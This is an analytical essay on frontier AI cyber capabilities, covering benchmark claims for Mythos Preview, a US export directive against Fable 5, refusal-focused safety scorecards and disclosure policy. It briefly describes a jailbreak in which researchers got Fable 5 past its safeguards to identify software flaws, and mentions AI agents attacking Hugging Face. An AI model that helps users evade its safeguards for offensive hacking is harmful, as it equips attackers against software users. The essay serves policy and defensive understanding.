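Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at building attacks, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some critics had understandably seen no difference between the two models, because several of the tests they relied on were nearly saturated and some results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Glasswing partners received.

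The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In May, 21 notable organizations published 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, and Epoch AI (2026) later counted even more in June. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

A security startup, AISLE, reported that small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, a forum discussion, includes the reply that even leading models missed the flaws when given no hints. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Palo Alto Networks, by contrast, said that Mythos Preview and similar models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

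Epoch AI concluded that AI's ability to build attacks had leapt, but that it was uncertain whether its ability to find flaws had too. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, is more reserved and describes the latest models' abilities as still "on trend".

This disagreement over the size of the leap matters less for preparing defenses than for deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next announcement. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, thinks there is an even chance that they have been, but argues that society should respond to what the model can do and where the trend is heading. A bank has the same flaws to fix whether Mythos Preview arrived seven months ahead of schedule or exactly on time.

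### What the June directive rested on

The US government issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted soon afterwards that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Outsiders know about the order only from leaks, lawyers and Anthropic.

According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the commerce secretary's letter gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the letter warned that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models. Both accounts can be right if the letter named this danger without giving evidence for it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce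 Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the restrictions: a power to place interim controls on technologies essential to national security, and a rule on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. None of the three accounts mentions a test score.

The immediate cause was a jailbreak. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary about this on June 11. The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models and then sent the order.

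Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, but so could all eight other models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, also said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

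If the jailbreak revealed so little, the model's underlying ability probably explains much of the alarm. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. Mayer Brown likewise thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government's fear some factual basis.

But officials must have known about the ability before June 12. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before the launch. They also describe a longer feud over military contracts and officials' anger that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to an agreed list of 111 that could use Mythos. The baseline therefore very likely played a part in the decision,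 but no public evidence shows that officials relied on a particular result, and distrust of the company seems to have mattered too.

The missing evidence was a test of what the jailbreak let people do. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much effort they need and how easily others could discover them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first criterion. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless programming.

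### How people misread the results

Officials may have taken results from the unprotected version as a description of the product, which is an easy mistake with any model sold in two versions. When Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Fable 5 with the classifiers blocking requests, the model made no progress, though nobody tried to evade the safeguards. That result describes the product. The results for Mythos help defenders prepare for similar models without protections.

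People also mistake a low refusal rate for danger. Suppose a weak model answers every dangerous request but gets only 5% of the answers right, while a strong model refuses 90% of the requests but is right 80% of the time when it answers. Dombrowski and colleagues' measure, which multiplies accuracy by compliance, gives the weak model a score of 0.05 and the strong one 0.08. The strong model is already somewhat more dangerous, and if someone removed its refusals, its score would rise to 0.8.

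Specialists get confused too, as the mix-up between the two versions of Mythos Preview showed. That is only indirect evidence about the general public, but people who don't follow the field are unlikely to do better.

### Scorecards that mostly measure refusals

Public scorecards make the second mistake more likely. On December 1, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis, which published *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched a Safety Index that combines five sets of tests. A model scores well if it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and the refusals count for more. The score is useful to a business choosing a chatbot, but a model that knows no chemistry could get the same score as one that could help make a nerve agent, as long as both refused equally well.

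The index tests closed models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models on local machines without safety classifiers. This reasonably imitates how a person might access each kind, but it doesn't produce a baseline for the open models because it leaves their trained refusals in place.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has a similar limitation. Its chemical and biological benchmarks measure how often safeguards fail, although the company describes its work as testing models "for harmful capabilities". In November, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini's safeguards failed about four times as often, but these rates don't measure how harmful the answers were. Astra would be the more dangerous product if its answers were more than about four times as harmful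 as Gemini's.

A rate per attempt can also sound more reassuring than it is. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 against Astra would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51), though OpenAI might close the account first. Both scorecards can stay, but each would be more useful alongside a measure of what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

### Advertising, advantage and help for attackers

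A company that says its model is too dangerous to sell is also saying that the model is very good. According to Built In, some people saw the restricted release of Mythos as posturing before Anthropic's share listing. In October 2025, David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, had accused the company of "regulatory capture" based on "fear-mongering".

A claim can be true even if the company making it benefits. Outsiders can check the claim, and here AISI's tests and Epoch AI's review supported the part about building attacks. The claim also hurt Anthropic in June, when it helped persuade officials to treat the company's products as a threat. The critics have a stronger case against figures that nobody outside the company can reproduce.

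Alarm can still help large firms at the expense of small ones. Glasswing's first partners were big American companies, which got months to repair their software while foreign governments and businesses were asking for access. After the June order, one person described the new situation to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". A large laboratory can pay for lawyers and wait through weeks of government testing far more easily than a startup.

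Open-weight models are one way to help small defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Publishing the test results at least lets small defenders learn for free what to prepare for, though it doesn't give them the tools that Glasswing's partners had.

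The remaining objection is that publication helps attackers, and some kinds clearly do. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 work backwards from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet sent to users. Each fix revealed where a flaw was. Programs like Glasswing produce many more fixes, so they give attackers more to study.

A test score reveals much less. Criminals may learn from it that a method is worth trying, or rival developers that an ability is achievable, but it doesn't identify a flaw in anybody's software. Developers can therefore publish what a model achieved and withhold the details of each attack until users have the fix. For software makers, it is more urgent to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.
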